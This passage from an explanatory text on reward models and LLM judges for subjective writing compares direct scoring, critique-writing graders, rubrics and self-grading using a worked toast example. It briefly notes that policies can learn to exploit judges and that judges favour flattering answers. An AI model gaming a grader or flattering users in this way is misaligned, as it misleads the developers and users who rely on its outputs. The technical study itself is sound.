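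To use expected scoring, a developer needs access to the judge's probabilities or must sample many scores and average them. The method helps little if the judge writes an explanation before scoring. With GPT-4o, explaining first cut the spread of the scores by more than half, which left the expected score close to the most likely one.

Direct scoring takes more compute per response than a small reward model, but it avoids one of the reward model's problems. A reward model is fitted to the old policy's responses, so it can become less accurate as the policy changes. Lee and colleagues trained two policies to summarise posts, one with each design, using the same small judge for both. People preferred the directly scored policy's summaries 60% of the time.

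### Judges that reason before the verdict

Developers usually train a generative reward model in two stages.

*Rewarding Creativity* started with more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations. Professional screenwriters had marked the better one in each pair without explaining why. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger general model, to write a comparison of each pair twice, once in each order. They kept a critique only if Gemini reached the same verdict both times and it matched the screenwriters' choice. About 1,400 pairs remained, and they fine-tuned smaller models to reproduce the critiques and verdicts. Training one model on another's output like this is called distillation.

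The researchers then trained the grader with reinforcement learning. It wrote several critiques of each pair, and each critique received a reward of +1 if its verdict matched the known label and −1 if it didn't. The researchers multiplied the reward by 1.5 for confident mistakes and hesitant successes and halved it for confident successes, to focus training on what the grader hadn't yet mastered. The labels came from the screenwriters' verdicts on the pairs that had failed the first filter and from new pairs on which several strong models agreed in both orders.

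The largest grader agreed with the screenwriters on 63.1% of 500 test pairs after distillation and on 68.3% after reinforcement learning. Gemini, the model it was distilled from, agreed with them on 60.0%. The grader did better than Gemini even before reinforcement learning, perhaps because it had learned only from critiques whose verdicts matched the screenwriters'. An ordinary reward model built from the same base model reached 54.1%.

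A model can learn to judge from its own critiques, without a stronger teacher. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3.1 8B write critiques and sorted them by whether the verdict matched the label. Fine-tuning on the matching critiques alone did not improve accuracy, which was 67.4% compared with 67.75% for the untrained judge. Training the model to prefer matching critiques to non-matching ones raised accuracy to 73.9%, about the level of an ordinary reward model on the same kind of prompt.

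Mahan and colleagues took a majority vote over 32 critiques for each pair. Grading four toasts this way, with every pair compared in both orders, would take 384 critiques. *Rewarding Creativity* reduces the number of comparisons by choosing one response at random as a reference and giving +1 to each response that beats it and −1 to each that doesn't. Four toasts then need three comparisons. But two toasts that both beat the reference get the same reward, even if one is much better than the other.

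Reasoning doesn't help every judge. Mahan and colleagues' untrained Llama picked the labelled winner 52.25% of the time when it answered at once, barely above chance, and 67.75% when it reasoned first. But when Wang, Zhang and Choi had the same Llama model score responses one at a time, explanations lowered its accuracy on RewardBench from 79.3% to 72.7%. Small models seem to need reasoning to compare two responses, but when they score a single response, reasoning mostly discards their uncertainty.

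Training a grader on verdicts also rewards lucky guesses. A model that reasons badly will seldom get the right answer to a hard maths problem, but a grader that guesses which of two responses is better will be right half the time and earn the full reward when it is. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared graders' critiques with critiques that people had written of the same pairs. The critique was flawed for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of one small reasoning grader's.

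In one of their examples, the prompt asks for a comforting message to a friend who has lost a job. The grader criticises the sympathetic message as possibly too sombre and praises the upbeat one for its energy. The human critic notices that the upbeat message makes light of the friend's pain, which is more important.

Wang and colleagues counted a critique as flawed when its main points differed too much from the human critic's. That is a harsh standard for subjective prompts, because two readers can prefer the same toast for different and equally good reasons. Still, graders became more accurate than those trained on verdicts alone when the researchers added a bonus for critiques that led to the right verdict and made the same main points as the human one. Human critiques are expensive, so the researchers also trained a second model to predict the bonus where no human critique existed. A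 policy can still learn to exploit a reasoning judge, which a later section covers.

### Grading against a rubric

The fourth design uses a rubric written for the particular prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, combine the judge's verdicts on its items as

r(x, y) = Σ wⱼcⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it doesn't. They give essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfalls, which they phrase as things the response avoids, get 0.9.

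A rubric for Maria's toast could use the same weights:

| Criterion | Weight | Toast B | Toast D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has fewer than sixty words | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| Thanks Maria or wishes her well | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Avoids stock phrases that would suit any retiree | 0.9 | yes | no |
| Gives her length of service | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| Mentions the red pencil or the month-end routine | 0.7 | yes | yes |
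| Ends by inviting people to drink | 0.3 | no | yes |

The weights add up to 4.6. Toast B earns 3.3 and scores 0.72, while toast D earns 3.7 and scores 0.80. D loses the pitfall item because it contains "a long and happy retirement". A more lenient judge would let that phrase pass, and D would then score 1.

Toast D is competent, but many people would rather hear toast B. In toast B, Maria's colleagues double-checked their sums because she would notice a mistake, and now they can't stop. This shows listeners what she was like without a single adjective, but the rubric has no item for this. The developer could add one, such as "shows Maria's effect on her colleagues", with a weight of 0.7. Toast B would then score 0.75 and toast D 0.70, reversing the ranking. But deciding whether a toast meets the new item takes the same kind of literary judgement that the rubric was meant to break into simple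 checks. The developer also thought of the item only after reading toast B.

Rubrics also commonly omit more ordinary requirements. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026), a catalogue of rubric defects, gives the example of a request for a 200-word email with a subject line. The rubric awards ten points for professional tone and five for grammar and spelling, so an email of any length with no subject line could get full marks.

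Gunjal and colleagues tested rubrics in medicine and science, where a reference answer usually exists. A language model read the reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. The researchers then trained a small policy on scores from these rubrics and measured it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The policy scored 35.9%, compared with 23.9% for one trained on plain 1-to-10 ratings and 34.8% for one trained on human-written rubrics. When the rubric writer couldn't see a reference answer, the score dropped to 32.0%. That result is the most relevant to toasts, which have no reference answer, although medical advice is very different from a retirement toast. HealthBench also grades by rubric, which may favour policies trained on rubrics.

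Gunjal and colleagues also found that using a fixed list of generic criteria for every prompt did worse than writing criteria for each prompt. The rubric that Lv and colleagues print for a report on network failures shows why, since its important criteria include a professional, objective tone, which suits that report but would ruin a toast. Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results by letting the judge read the whole rubric and give one score from 1 to 10, instead of adding up separate verdicts. This lets the judge credit toast B's joke. It's also cheaper, with one call per toast instead of six, but nobody can see which criterion decided the result.

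Writing a rubric for every prompt by hand is slow, and in 2026 several groups automated it. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) built rubrics for about 110,000 prompts. Several models are given a sample response when they draft criteria, which keeps the criteria relevant to what models actually write. Another step merges the drafts. A model then compares two excellent responses and adds criteria for whatever makes one of them exceptional. Writing prompts have more than 30 criteria each on average, so grading four toasts item by item would take over 120 judgements.

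*Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) instead reduces the number of criteria. Its system proposes 15 to 20 qualities for each writing prompt, merges those that overlap to leave five to eight, and describes what each level of each quality looks like. Merging keeps the same quality from being counted twice. If a toast rubric had separate items for warmth and heartfelt tone, toast A would get credit for both. On WritingBench, scored from 0 to 1 by an automated evaluator, a small model trained with these rubrics scored 0.097 higher than one trained with rubrics that a model had written in a single step.

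### Self-grading in Kimi K2

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a method that combines rubrics with pairwise comparison and uses the same model as writer and judge. Kimi K2 writes several responses to a prompt. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) explains that another instance of the model then compares them in pairs against three sets of rubrics. The comparisons produce a ranking, which supplies the reward.

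The core rubrics describe the assistant Moonshot wants. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, lists them as clarity, conversational fluency and objective interaction. The prescriptive rubrics block known tricks, with rules against opening praise and self-justification. The rule about praise makes sense because LLM judges often choose flattering answers. Moonshot's data team writes the third set by hand for particular kinds of request. The judge must apply some of the rubrics but may weigh others against its own tendencies, so its verdicts can't always be predicted from the rubrics.

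Moonshot first taught the model to judge by fine-tuning it on public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, it kept updating the judge on tasks with checkable answers, on the theory that accuracy there would carry over to subjective tasks. That's plausible for habits such as reading the request closely, but it's less clear why practice at checking arithmetic would help the judge choose between toasts B and D. In July 2025 Kimi K2 ranked fifth overall, and first among open models, on a public leaderboard based on over 3,000 user votes, but that result reflects all of its training, so it doesn't show whether the judge's accuracy carried over.

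### Order, self-preference and wording

LLM judges share the human weakness for long answers described in the previous section. They also have faults of their own.

A judge's verdict can depend on which response it reads first. Lee and colleagues found this especially in smaller models, and the usual correction is to judge both orders and average the results. Suppose a judge gives toast B an 80% chance of being better than toast D when B comes first, and a 40% chance when B comes second. The average is 60%, a slight preference for B. If the judge reports only a winner, it picks B in the first order and D in the second, which makes a tie, so it is better to average the probabilities.

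Averaging doubles the number of judgements needed and removes the advantage of a position, but the judge can still be wrong about which response is better. In Wang, Zhang and Choi's tests, GPT-4o's best accuracy with both orders was 87.3% on MT-Bench, a set of everyday requests, counting only pairs on which the human raters were unanimous. Toasts are much harder to judge. *Rewarding Creativity* used a stricter rule, discarding any pair on which Gemini's verdicts were inconsistent or disagreed with the screenwriters', which removed roughly two thirds of the data. Strict filtering also removes the close calls, which a grader needs to learn from to choose among several good toasts.

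Judges also tend to prefer text that they or related models wrote. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) lists this self-preference, along with order bias, among the known causes of disagreement with people. It matters most when a method chooses among responses from several models, as Li and colleagues' does. If a single policy wrote all four toasts, a judge can't favour one because of which model wrote it. A related judge may still prefer the toast most typical of its model family, and for many chat models that would be toast A.

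Self-grading can still work. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, the judge was the same model as the policy before training, yet people preferred the trained policy's replies to the original's 66% of the time.

The usual correction for self-preference is to use a judge from another family or to pool several judges. Liu and colleagues pooled six small judges from several families and compared the results with human scores, using a correlation that is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they match. The average correlation was 0.30 with equal weights and 0.38 when a trained model set each judge's weight for each response. The best single judge reached 0.34, so the advantage of pooling was statistically uncertain in that set of tests. Choosing judges for variety can even hurt, since a trio from three different families did worse than a trio that included two from the same family.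 Pooling also can't remove a preference that all the judges share.

Small changes to the instructions also change the scores. Liu and colleagues asked judges to score on five different scales, from 1–3 up to 1–100. Across 30 combinations of judge and dataset, each scale was the best for at least one combination. Lee and colleagues found that detailed instructions and worked examples made the judge agree more with people on some tasks but not on others. One standard remedy is to vary the wording. Bai and colleagues spread their labels over 16 differently worded principles, which made the reward model more robust than using one principle throughout. The other is to choose the instructions using human scores. Liu and colleagues chose the scale for each judge and dataset on a set of human-scored examples, which worked better than always using 1–5 or 1–10. Collecting those human scores reduces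 the savings from using an AI judge.

Worse, loose wording in a rubric leads judges to give credit to responses that don't meet the criterion. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, took 1,000 responses that had earned credit on some criterion and had a model delete everything that met it, leaving the general remarks. As judges, GPT-4o mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time and the newer GPT-5.4 mini 69.8%. One criterion called for asking where a patient lived, and the judge gave full credit to a response that only noted that guidelines vary by region.

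These were medical conversations, but the toast rubric has the same weakness. A judge might decide that toast A's "warmth, wisdom and dedication" satisfies a criterion such as "mentions Maria's work", but "names one thing Maria did" is harder to satisfy with general praise. Fan and Yoon's method rewrites vague criteria in this way during training. It also scores each criterion three times, for whether the response meets the requirement, contains the required content and supports it, and counts only the lowest score. The method raised the trained models' accuracy on a set of medical research questions by 6 to 20 percentage points compared with a fixed judge.

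### Whose taste an AI judge expresses

An LLM judge learns what good writing looks like from its training text, and then from the examples and preference labels its developers chose. Its instructions also shape its judgements. For example, telling it to pick what a "polite and friendly person" would say favours toast A over toast C. Bai and colleagues say that they chose their principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research, and that a wider group of people should rework them.

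Human judgement still shapes a grader built from AI judgements, but it enters earlier and is harder to see. In *Rewarding Creativity*, screenwriters labelled the stories, but the grader learned to write critiques only from cases where Gemini's judgement matched their labels. *Writer-R1* used a single model, Qwen3-32B, to expand the set of prompts, write the rubrics and candidate responses, and grade those responses. The preferences in that training data come largely from Qwen's developers and the people whose text and labels they used, none of whom saw the prompts.

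People can read 16 written principles more easily than tens of thousands of human labels, so Bai and colleagues argue that the principles make training more transparent. But the reward model learns from the 182,831 labels, which also depend on how the judge interprets "polite". To learn how it does, a developer has to read a sample of the labels, just as with human raters. The developer can also ask human raters why they chose as they did, and can see where they disagree with each other. An LLM judge will give a reason on request, but Wang and colleagues found that the reason can be poor even when the verdict is right.

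## Which kind of grader agrees better with people

AI labels are cheaper than human ones, so a developer needs to know whether they produce a worse policy. The most direct test is to train one policy on preference pairs labelled by people and another on the same pairs labelled by an AI, keep everything else the same, and ask people which policy's outputs they prefer. Lee and colleagues did this for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a conversation and replying harmlessly.

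Each task had an existing set of human preference pairs. One reward model learned from the human labels, and the other learned from labels that PaLM 2 Large, a Google model from 2023, gave the same pairs. Each was then used to train a much smaller PaLM 2 policy by reinforcement learning. Human evaluators compared the two trained policies' outputs with each other and with outputs from the policy before this training.

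| Human verdict | Policy trained on AI labels | Policy trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting policy's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting policy's | 63% | 64% |
| Replies rated harmless (starting policy: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

When evaluators compared the two policies directly, they chose the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split. The policy trained on AI labels did have a significant advantage in harmlessness.

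The policies performed equally well even though PaLM 2 matched the human label on only about 69% of the helpfulness pairs. That is less surprising given that InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other only 73% of the time. On summaries, PaLM 2 matched the human label 78% of the time, compared with an estimated 73–77% agreement between people. This comparison favors PaLM 2, though, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the human rater was highly confident, while the human figure covers the whole dataset.

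The experiment shows that AI labels can replace human ones for some tasks, but those tasks are a poor guide to toasts because they depend little on taste. A reader can check a summary against the original post, and the helpfulness labels recorded which reply was more informative and honest. Lee and colleagues also tried the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which uses Reddit users' votes. After they corrected for length, neither human nor AI labels produced a meaningful improvement over the starting policy.

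### When people check an AI-trained policy

More recently, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* compared graders by training the same small policy several times on the same prompts, changing only the reward. One run used a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, an ordinary reward model trained on preference data that people and AI systems curated together. The other runs used a general language model as the judge.

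On WritingBench, the policy scored 50.4 before training. Training raised this to 53.2 when the judge gave each response one overall score, 57.9 when the judge used a rubric, and 58.4 when the two scores were combined. Adding code checks to that combination gave 59.3. Training with the ordinary reward model gave 58.7, which is higher than the judge's overall score alone and about the same as the judge with a rubric. On IFEval, which tests explicit instructions such as word limits, the ordinary reward model lowered the policy's score from 57.1 to 56.1, while the full combination of judge, rubric and code checks raised it to 69.2.

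However, GPT-4.1 scored the writing, and a policy trained to score well with one language model may score well with another without producing responses that people prefer. The researchers therefore ran a small blind check in which several LLM judges and three ordinary users compared responses from policies before and after training. Reportedly, the LLM judges preferred the trained policy in 56.7% to 62.0% of comparisons, while the human majority preferred it in 50.7%, with more ties.

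The ties make the human figure hard to interpret. If it counts only outright wins and another 20% of comparisons were ties, the trained policy lost just 29% of comparisons and people clearly liked it better. If each tie counts as half a win, people saw almost no difference. The researchers treat the check as a sanity test, too small for firm conclusions. Still, the gap between the judges and the people is in the direction expected if LLM judges share tastes that people don't.

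### Agreement with experts

Training policies takes a lot of compute, so most studies test the grader alone by counting how often it picks the response that people preferred from a pair. For subjective prompts, many of these pairs contain an obvious mistake, so a grader can score well by detecting mistakes even if it can't predict which response people would prefer when neither has one.

Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, tried to remove that shortcut. They had 20 language models respond to writing prompts in 51 categories, including poems, eulogies, thank-you letters and speeches. An automatic screen discarded about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual mistakes or failure to follow the prompt. Eleven annotators experienced in judging creative work took eight hours of training, then scored responses from 0 to 3. A 2 meant competent but predictable,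 which describes toast D quite well, and a 3 meant creative enough to publish.

The resulting test, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese ones. A pair qualified only if at least two of three annotators favoured the same response. This condition can exclude a pair only if some annotators call it a tie, because three people choosing between two responses otherwise always produce a majority. The two scores also had to differ by at least one point, which did more to remove close calls. The preferred English responses averaged 2.9 and the rejected ones 1.6.

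The experts saw clear differences, but most graders matched their choices little more often than guessing would, which is 50% of the time. Ordinary reward models picked the experts' choice 52.7% of the time on average, and LLM judges with no special training 53.9%. One generative reward model reached 81.8%.

Ying and colleagues claim much more than their results support when they conclude that a grader needs to reason before its verdict to judge subjective quality. The 81.8% is the score of a single model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, on the English pairs, and it scored 73.3% on the Chinese ones. The other two generative reward models, from the same family, scored 56.8% and 62.5% in English. The three models averaged 64.6% across both languages. The best ordinary reward model scored 62.6% in English, about the same as the second-best generative one. Random guessing on 1,200 pairs would rarely score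 more than three percentage points from 50%, so that ordinary model had learned something about writing.

Reasoning didn't help the general LLM judges either. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length, scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which doesn't, scored highest of the general judges, at 68.7%. Across the judges, the correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy was 0.08.

The 52.7% average for ordinary reward models covers only four models, and one of them, AceMath-7B, was built to grade mathematics. The published table also gives AceMath-7B and the much larger Skywork-Gemma-2-27B identical English scores in all eight genres. That would almost never happen with two unrelated models, so at least one row is presumably a copying error, and neither model's English score is safe to use. Leaving out both rows, however, raises the average only to 54.7%.

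The pairs are also less closely matched for length than the paper suggests. In English, the preferred responses averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, though a few very long responses account for much of that gap, and the medians were 962 and 792. A grader that always favoured the longer response would probably have beaten chance. Many graders favour length, which makes their low scores more surprising.

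Some of the errors look like a shared preference rather than random noise. On the English play and film scripts, 13 of the 14 LLM judges agreed with the experts less than half the time, and three agreed only 17.4% of the time. The scores suggest there were only 23 pairs of scripts, so each judge's figure is unreliable. But if the judges had been guessing, about half would have scored above 50%. They seem to have liked something in the scripts that the experts marked down.

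### Judges from 2026

Those LLM judges date from 2025 or earlier. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (June 2026), Chen, Dong and colleagues tested newer judges on 263 of the same pairs and on research reports, scientific surveys and other long documents.

| Judge | Agreement with the experts | Same position chosen after swapping the order |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 63.9% | 21.3% |
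| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 61.6% | 16.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51.1% | 78.7% |

With 263 pairs, each agreement figure could be off by about six points either way, so the ranking of the judges is unreliable. Overall, the judges do somewhat better than chance, and the newer and more capable ones have no clear advantage. However, the test included no Claude or Gemini models, and developers have released stronger models since June.

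Giving the judges a rubric raised GPT-5.2 to 57.2% but helped none of the others. On one set of research reports, rubrics raised the judges' average from 54.8% to 70.8%. It is easier to specify in a rubric what a thorough report should contain than what makes a story good.

The last column of the table helps to explain the low scores. Chen and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. A judge that picks the first response both times is right once and wrong once, so it scores exactly 50% on that pair. If this happens on a fraction f of pairs, and the judge is right on a fraction a of the rest, then

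accuracy = 0.5f + a(1 − f)

For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, f is 0.62 and the accuracy is 0.584, so a is about 0.72, though this is a rough figure because it rests on only about 100 pairs. The same calculation gives about 0.57 for Kimi-K2.6. Both figures assume that the judges declared no ties. DeepSeek-V4-Flash contradicted itself on most pairs but was right fairly often when its verdict survived the swap, whereas Kimi-K2.6 was consistent but often wrong. A developer who swaps the order and discards contradictory verdicts would therefore gain a lot of accuracy with DeepSeek-V4-Flash but would lose most of the pairs. With Kimi-K2.6, the developer would gain almost nothing.

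### Agreement with ordinary readers

Graders do better at predicting what a large crowd likes. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses stories from a Reddit forum where people write stories in reply to others' prompts and readers vote for the stories they enjoy. It pairs stories written for the same prompt and counts the one with more votes as better.

Votes also reflect things other than quality, and the researchers corrected for two of them. An early story has longer to collect votes, so they used a pair only if the more popular story had appeared later. The more popular story was also the longer one in 65% of pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. A small reward model trained without the posting-time correction never got past 65% on the test, even with far more data. One trained without the length correction stopped at 70% and had mostly learned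 to pick the longer story.

On the 2,480 test pairs, the best general LLM judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the voters 73% of the time. An ordinary reward model and a generative one, each trained on 43,827 older pairs from the same forum, both reached 78%. The ordinary one started from Llama 3.1 8B, which agreed with the voters 58% of the time when used as a judge without this training.

Here, too, written reasoning did not help. The generative model that reached 78% named the better story without explaining its choice. When Fein and colleagues trained a version to explain its choice first, accuracy fell to 72%. That version had learned to imitate explanations by GPT-4.1, which agreed with the voters only 70% of the time as a judge, so it may have picked up GPT-4.1's preferences along with its reasoning. The result is evidence against copying another model's explanations, but it is weaker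 evidence about graders that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, like the screenwriters' grader in the previous section.

Fein and colleagues tested whether a grader trained on Reddit votes also works on stories that a language model writes. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and their best reward model ranked them. For each prompt, 10 to 13 crowdworkers then compared the top and bottom stories. They chose the top story 56.4% of the time.

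The 56.4% is a small preference for the best of 64 over the worst. Part of the drop from 78% is because the Reddit figure counts how often the grader matched the crowd's overall verdict, while the 56.4% counts individual votes. If 60% of readers prefer one story, a perfect grader matches the crowd every time but an individual reader only 60% of the time. Stories by the same model on the same prompt may also differ less than stories by different people. Both differences matter to a developer choosing among a policy's own responses.

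### Choosing one story from four

A developer usually has more than two responses to choose from. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduced StoryRMB, a test with 1,133 prompts in which the grader must find the best of four stories. The best existing grader, GPT-4o, succeeded 66.3% of the time. Guessing would succeed only 25% of the time on this test, so GPT-4o's score is not necessarily worse than the 73% on LitBench.

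The Bradley-Terry formula offers a rough conversion. Suppose the best story leads each of the other three by the same score gap d, and the grader chooses each story with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Then

P(best of four) = exp(d) / (exp(d) + 3)

A success rate of 66.3% gives exp(d) ≈ 5.9, so the same grader would be right 5.9/6.9, or about 86%, of the time if it chose between only two stories.

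| Grader | Right among four | Rough equivalent for a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% | 50% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 32.7% | 59% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 49.7% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.8% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 66.3% | 86% |
| StoryReward-Qwen, trained by Xia and colleagues | 75.0% | 90% |

On this test, general LLM judges clearly beat existing ordinary reward models, several of which did worse than guessing. But the way the researchers chose the right answers probably favours LLM judges. Four language models scored the stories. When their rankings broadly agreed, a majority vote decided the order and people then checked it. People ranked the stories from scratch only when the models strongly disagreed. A person checking a reasonable-looking ranking is likely to accept it, so an LLM judge gets some credit for agreeing with other LLMs.

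Existing graders did significantly worse on items where a person wrote the preferred story and language models wrote the rejected ones than on items where language models wrote all four. Xia and colleagues take this as a sign that graders favour machine-written stories. If so, training a policy on these graders' scores would do little to make it write more like a person.

Their reward model, StoryReward, was trained on about 100,000 pairs. Some were labeled using readership figures, and others compared a human story, or a continuation guided by one, with a machine-written alternative. A language model labeled the rest, which by subtraction is roughly half, so StoryReward's lead over GPT-4o doesn't show that human labels are better than AI ones. The researchers do credit the human-written stories for its good results on items where a person wrote the best story.

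Another experiment used only human rankings. Llama 3.1 70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 prompts, and annotators ranked them. They ranked StoryReward-Qwen's choice above that of each of five ordinary reward models on 68% to 75% of prompts, and below it on 14% to 26%. This shows the value of training an ordinary reward model on stories, but the comparison didn't include GPT-4o, so it doesn't show whether such a model beats a good LLM judge.

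### Why the scores differ so much

The three writing tests differ in almost every part of their design.

| Test | Who wrote the responses | Whose choice counts as right | Options | Best general LLM judge | Best specialised grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LitBench | Reddit users | Reddit voters | 2 | 73% | 78% |
| WritingPreferenceBench, English | 20 language models | Trained expert annotators | 2 | 69% | 82% |
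| StoryRMB | Language models and some people | Language models, with human checks | 4 | 66% | 75% |

Differences between the models tested explain only part of the variation, because the same model can do well on one test and badly on another. DeepSeek-R1 agreed with the Reddit voters on 71.0% of pairs and with the experts on 49.3% of English pairs. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the figures were 70.0% and 56.6%.

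Unclear labels can't explain the drop. WritingPreferenceBench kept only pairs with a gap of a full point on a four-point scale, while LitBench counted a story with 14 votes as better than one with 10, so the experts' preferences should, if anything, have been easier to predict.

It is more likely that LLM judges' tastes are closer to a crowd's than to an expert's. This would fit the earlier finding that expert readers strongly preferred human passages to AI ones while lay readers were nearly evenly split. Fein and colleagues also tried their Reddit-trained reward model on five other writing tests, most of which used machine-written text and experts' labels. It scored 66.8% on one and between 47% and 54% on the other four, so what it had learned from Reddit voters was of little use for predicting those labels.

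The texts also differed, so the readers may not be the whole explanation. Stories by Reddit users vary a great deal, and some of the losing ones were confusing or oddly worded. On WritingPreferenceBench, language models wrote both responses, and a screen had already removed the worst. The judges' instructions differed as well. Fein and colleagues tried several prompts on 500 labelled pairs, including some that told the judge to predict Reddit votes, and kept the most accurate one for each model family. Ying and colleagues gave every judge the same instructions, to consider creativity, style and emotional resonance. Separating these explanations would require showing both groups of readers the same pairs and giving the judges the same instructions.

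In all three tests, the best specialised grader beat the best general LLM judge. On LitBench and StoryRMB, the specialised graders had an advantage because their training data resembled the test. A developer can get the same advantage by collecting labels from its target readers on the kind of text the policy writes. A general-purpose reward model trained by someone else is likely to do much worse, and on stories it can easily do worse than an LLM judge with no training for the task.

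### Agreement with the person who asked

Maria's colleague doesn't need the toast that Reddit users or a panel of speechwriters would choose. None of the three writing tests measures agreement with the person who made the request. In one, the Reddit user who posted the prompt has one vote among many, and in the other two, the prompts didn't come from someone who needed the writing.

A grader can get a perfect score on a test based on majority preference and still pick the wrong toast for everyone in the minority, as in the earlier 60/40 split. Better labels from the same people won't help those users, because the grader already predicts the majority's choice. It needs information about the individual user, such as whether they dread public speaking.

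The best evidence on individual users comes from the study of people's own ChatGPT histories described earlier. A simple model fitted to other participants' choices clearly beat both an LLM judge and off-the-shelf reward models, so here too the grader that had learned from relevant human choices did best. But those choices were about how an assistant should use personal information, and a preference for a short, dry toast over a warm one may be harder to predict from other people's choices.

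## Selecting training data with a grader

Rejection sampling has no standard implementation, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so developers work out most of the details by experiment. Some of those details determine whether the policy's training data includes any toasts.

### The procedure in order

The developer first chooses prompts. Reusing the ones from earlier supervised fine-tuning is simplest, but Lambert warns that this can cause overfitting. For Llama 3, released in 2024, Meta used the prompts it had gathered while collecting human preference pairs.

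The next choice is the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the policy picks each piece of text. Near zero, the policy writes almost the same toast every time, so the grader has little to choose between. At very high temperatures, most of the toasts are nonsense. For Llama 3's responses in languages other than English, Meta at first drew temperatures at random from 0.2 to 1. High temperatures could make the responses more creative, but they also made the model switch between languages, so Meta used 0.6 in the final round.

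The developer also sets N, the number of candidates per prompt. Meta typically sampled between 10 and 30. The compute needed to generate and score candidates grows in proportion to N.

The grader then scores every candidate. People could do this instead, and *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) introduces the method that way, since picking the best of several responses is much easier than writing a good one. With tens of thousands of prompts, though, developers need an automatic grader, and the choice of grader affects the result. *C2* (2026) sampled eight responses per prompt and fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the best ones. It did this with two graders, one that wrote a rubric before judging and one that reasoned without a rubric. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a language model to judge responses to everyday requests,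 the length-corrected win rate was 41.3% with the rubric-writing grader and 39.3% with the other. The rubric-writing grader took about 2.4 times as long per example.

After selecting responses, the developer removes near-duplicates. A policy that writes 500 toasts may end most of them by asking people to raise their glasses. Meta grouped Llama 3's training conversations by meaning and ranked the conversations in each group by quality and difficulty. It then went down each list, keeping a conversation only if it wasn't too similar to those already kept. Meta also used simple rules to reduce emojis, exclamation marks and apologies, which were too common in the early data.

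Developers usually mix the selected responses with other training data, because a selected set seldom has the same balance as the original. *CacheRL* (2026), a study of agents that call software tools, kept the 673 of 1,527 example runs whose answers GPT-5 scored at least 3 out of 5. These runs averaged 1.5 tool calls, compared with 8.1 in the original data, because they came from a pool limited to short runs. Training on the selected runs alone reduced the rate of tool use from 83% to 52%. Training on the selected and original data together restored the variety of tool use and kept the improvement in answers.

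Fine-tuning usually starts from the policy version that generated the candidates. The new policy can then generate candidates for another round. Meta repeated the cycle several times, usually sampling from the best model of the previous round.

Fine-tuning a policy on any of its own responses may change it, so a better policy at the end doesn't prove that the grader helped. To check, Lambert suggests training a second copy on randomly chosen responses to the same prompts. If that copy does just as well, the grader's choices added nothing useful.

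### Which responses to keep

Suppose a developer has three prompts: Maria's toast, a letter of condolence to a neighbour, and a limerick about a late train. The policy writes four responses to each, and a reward model gives them these invented scores:

| Prompt | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Letter | 3.1 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Limerick | 0.4 | −0.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

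The developer could keep the best response to each prompt, the three highest scores overall, or everything above a threshold such as 1.5.

| Rule | Toasts kept | Letters kept | Limericks kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best per prompt | A | B | C |
| Best three overall | none | A, B, D | none |
| Everything above 1.5 | A, D | A, B, C, D | none |

Keeping the three highest-scoring responses overall selects only condolence letters. Using the threshold keeps two toasts as well, but letters make up two thirds of the training set and there are still no limericks.

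With checkable tasks, a threshold at least has a clear meaning. Correct answers to different prompts are equally correct, so the filter drops a prompt only when the policy got it wrong every time. Losing those prompts can still hurt performance. When Meta kept only the Llama 3 coding examples that got a perfect score from a model judge, benchmark scores fell at first because the filter had removed too many of the hardest prompts. Meta had to revise responses to some of those prompts until they passed.

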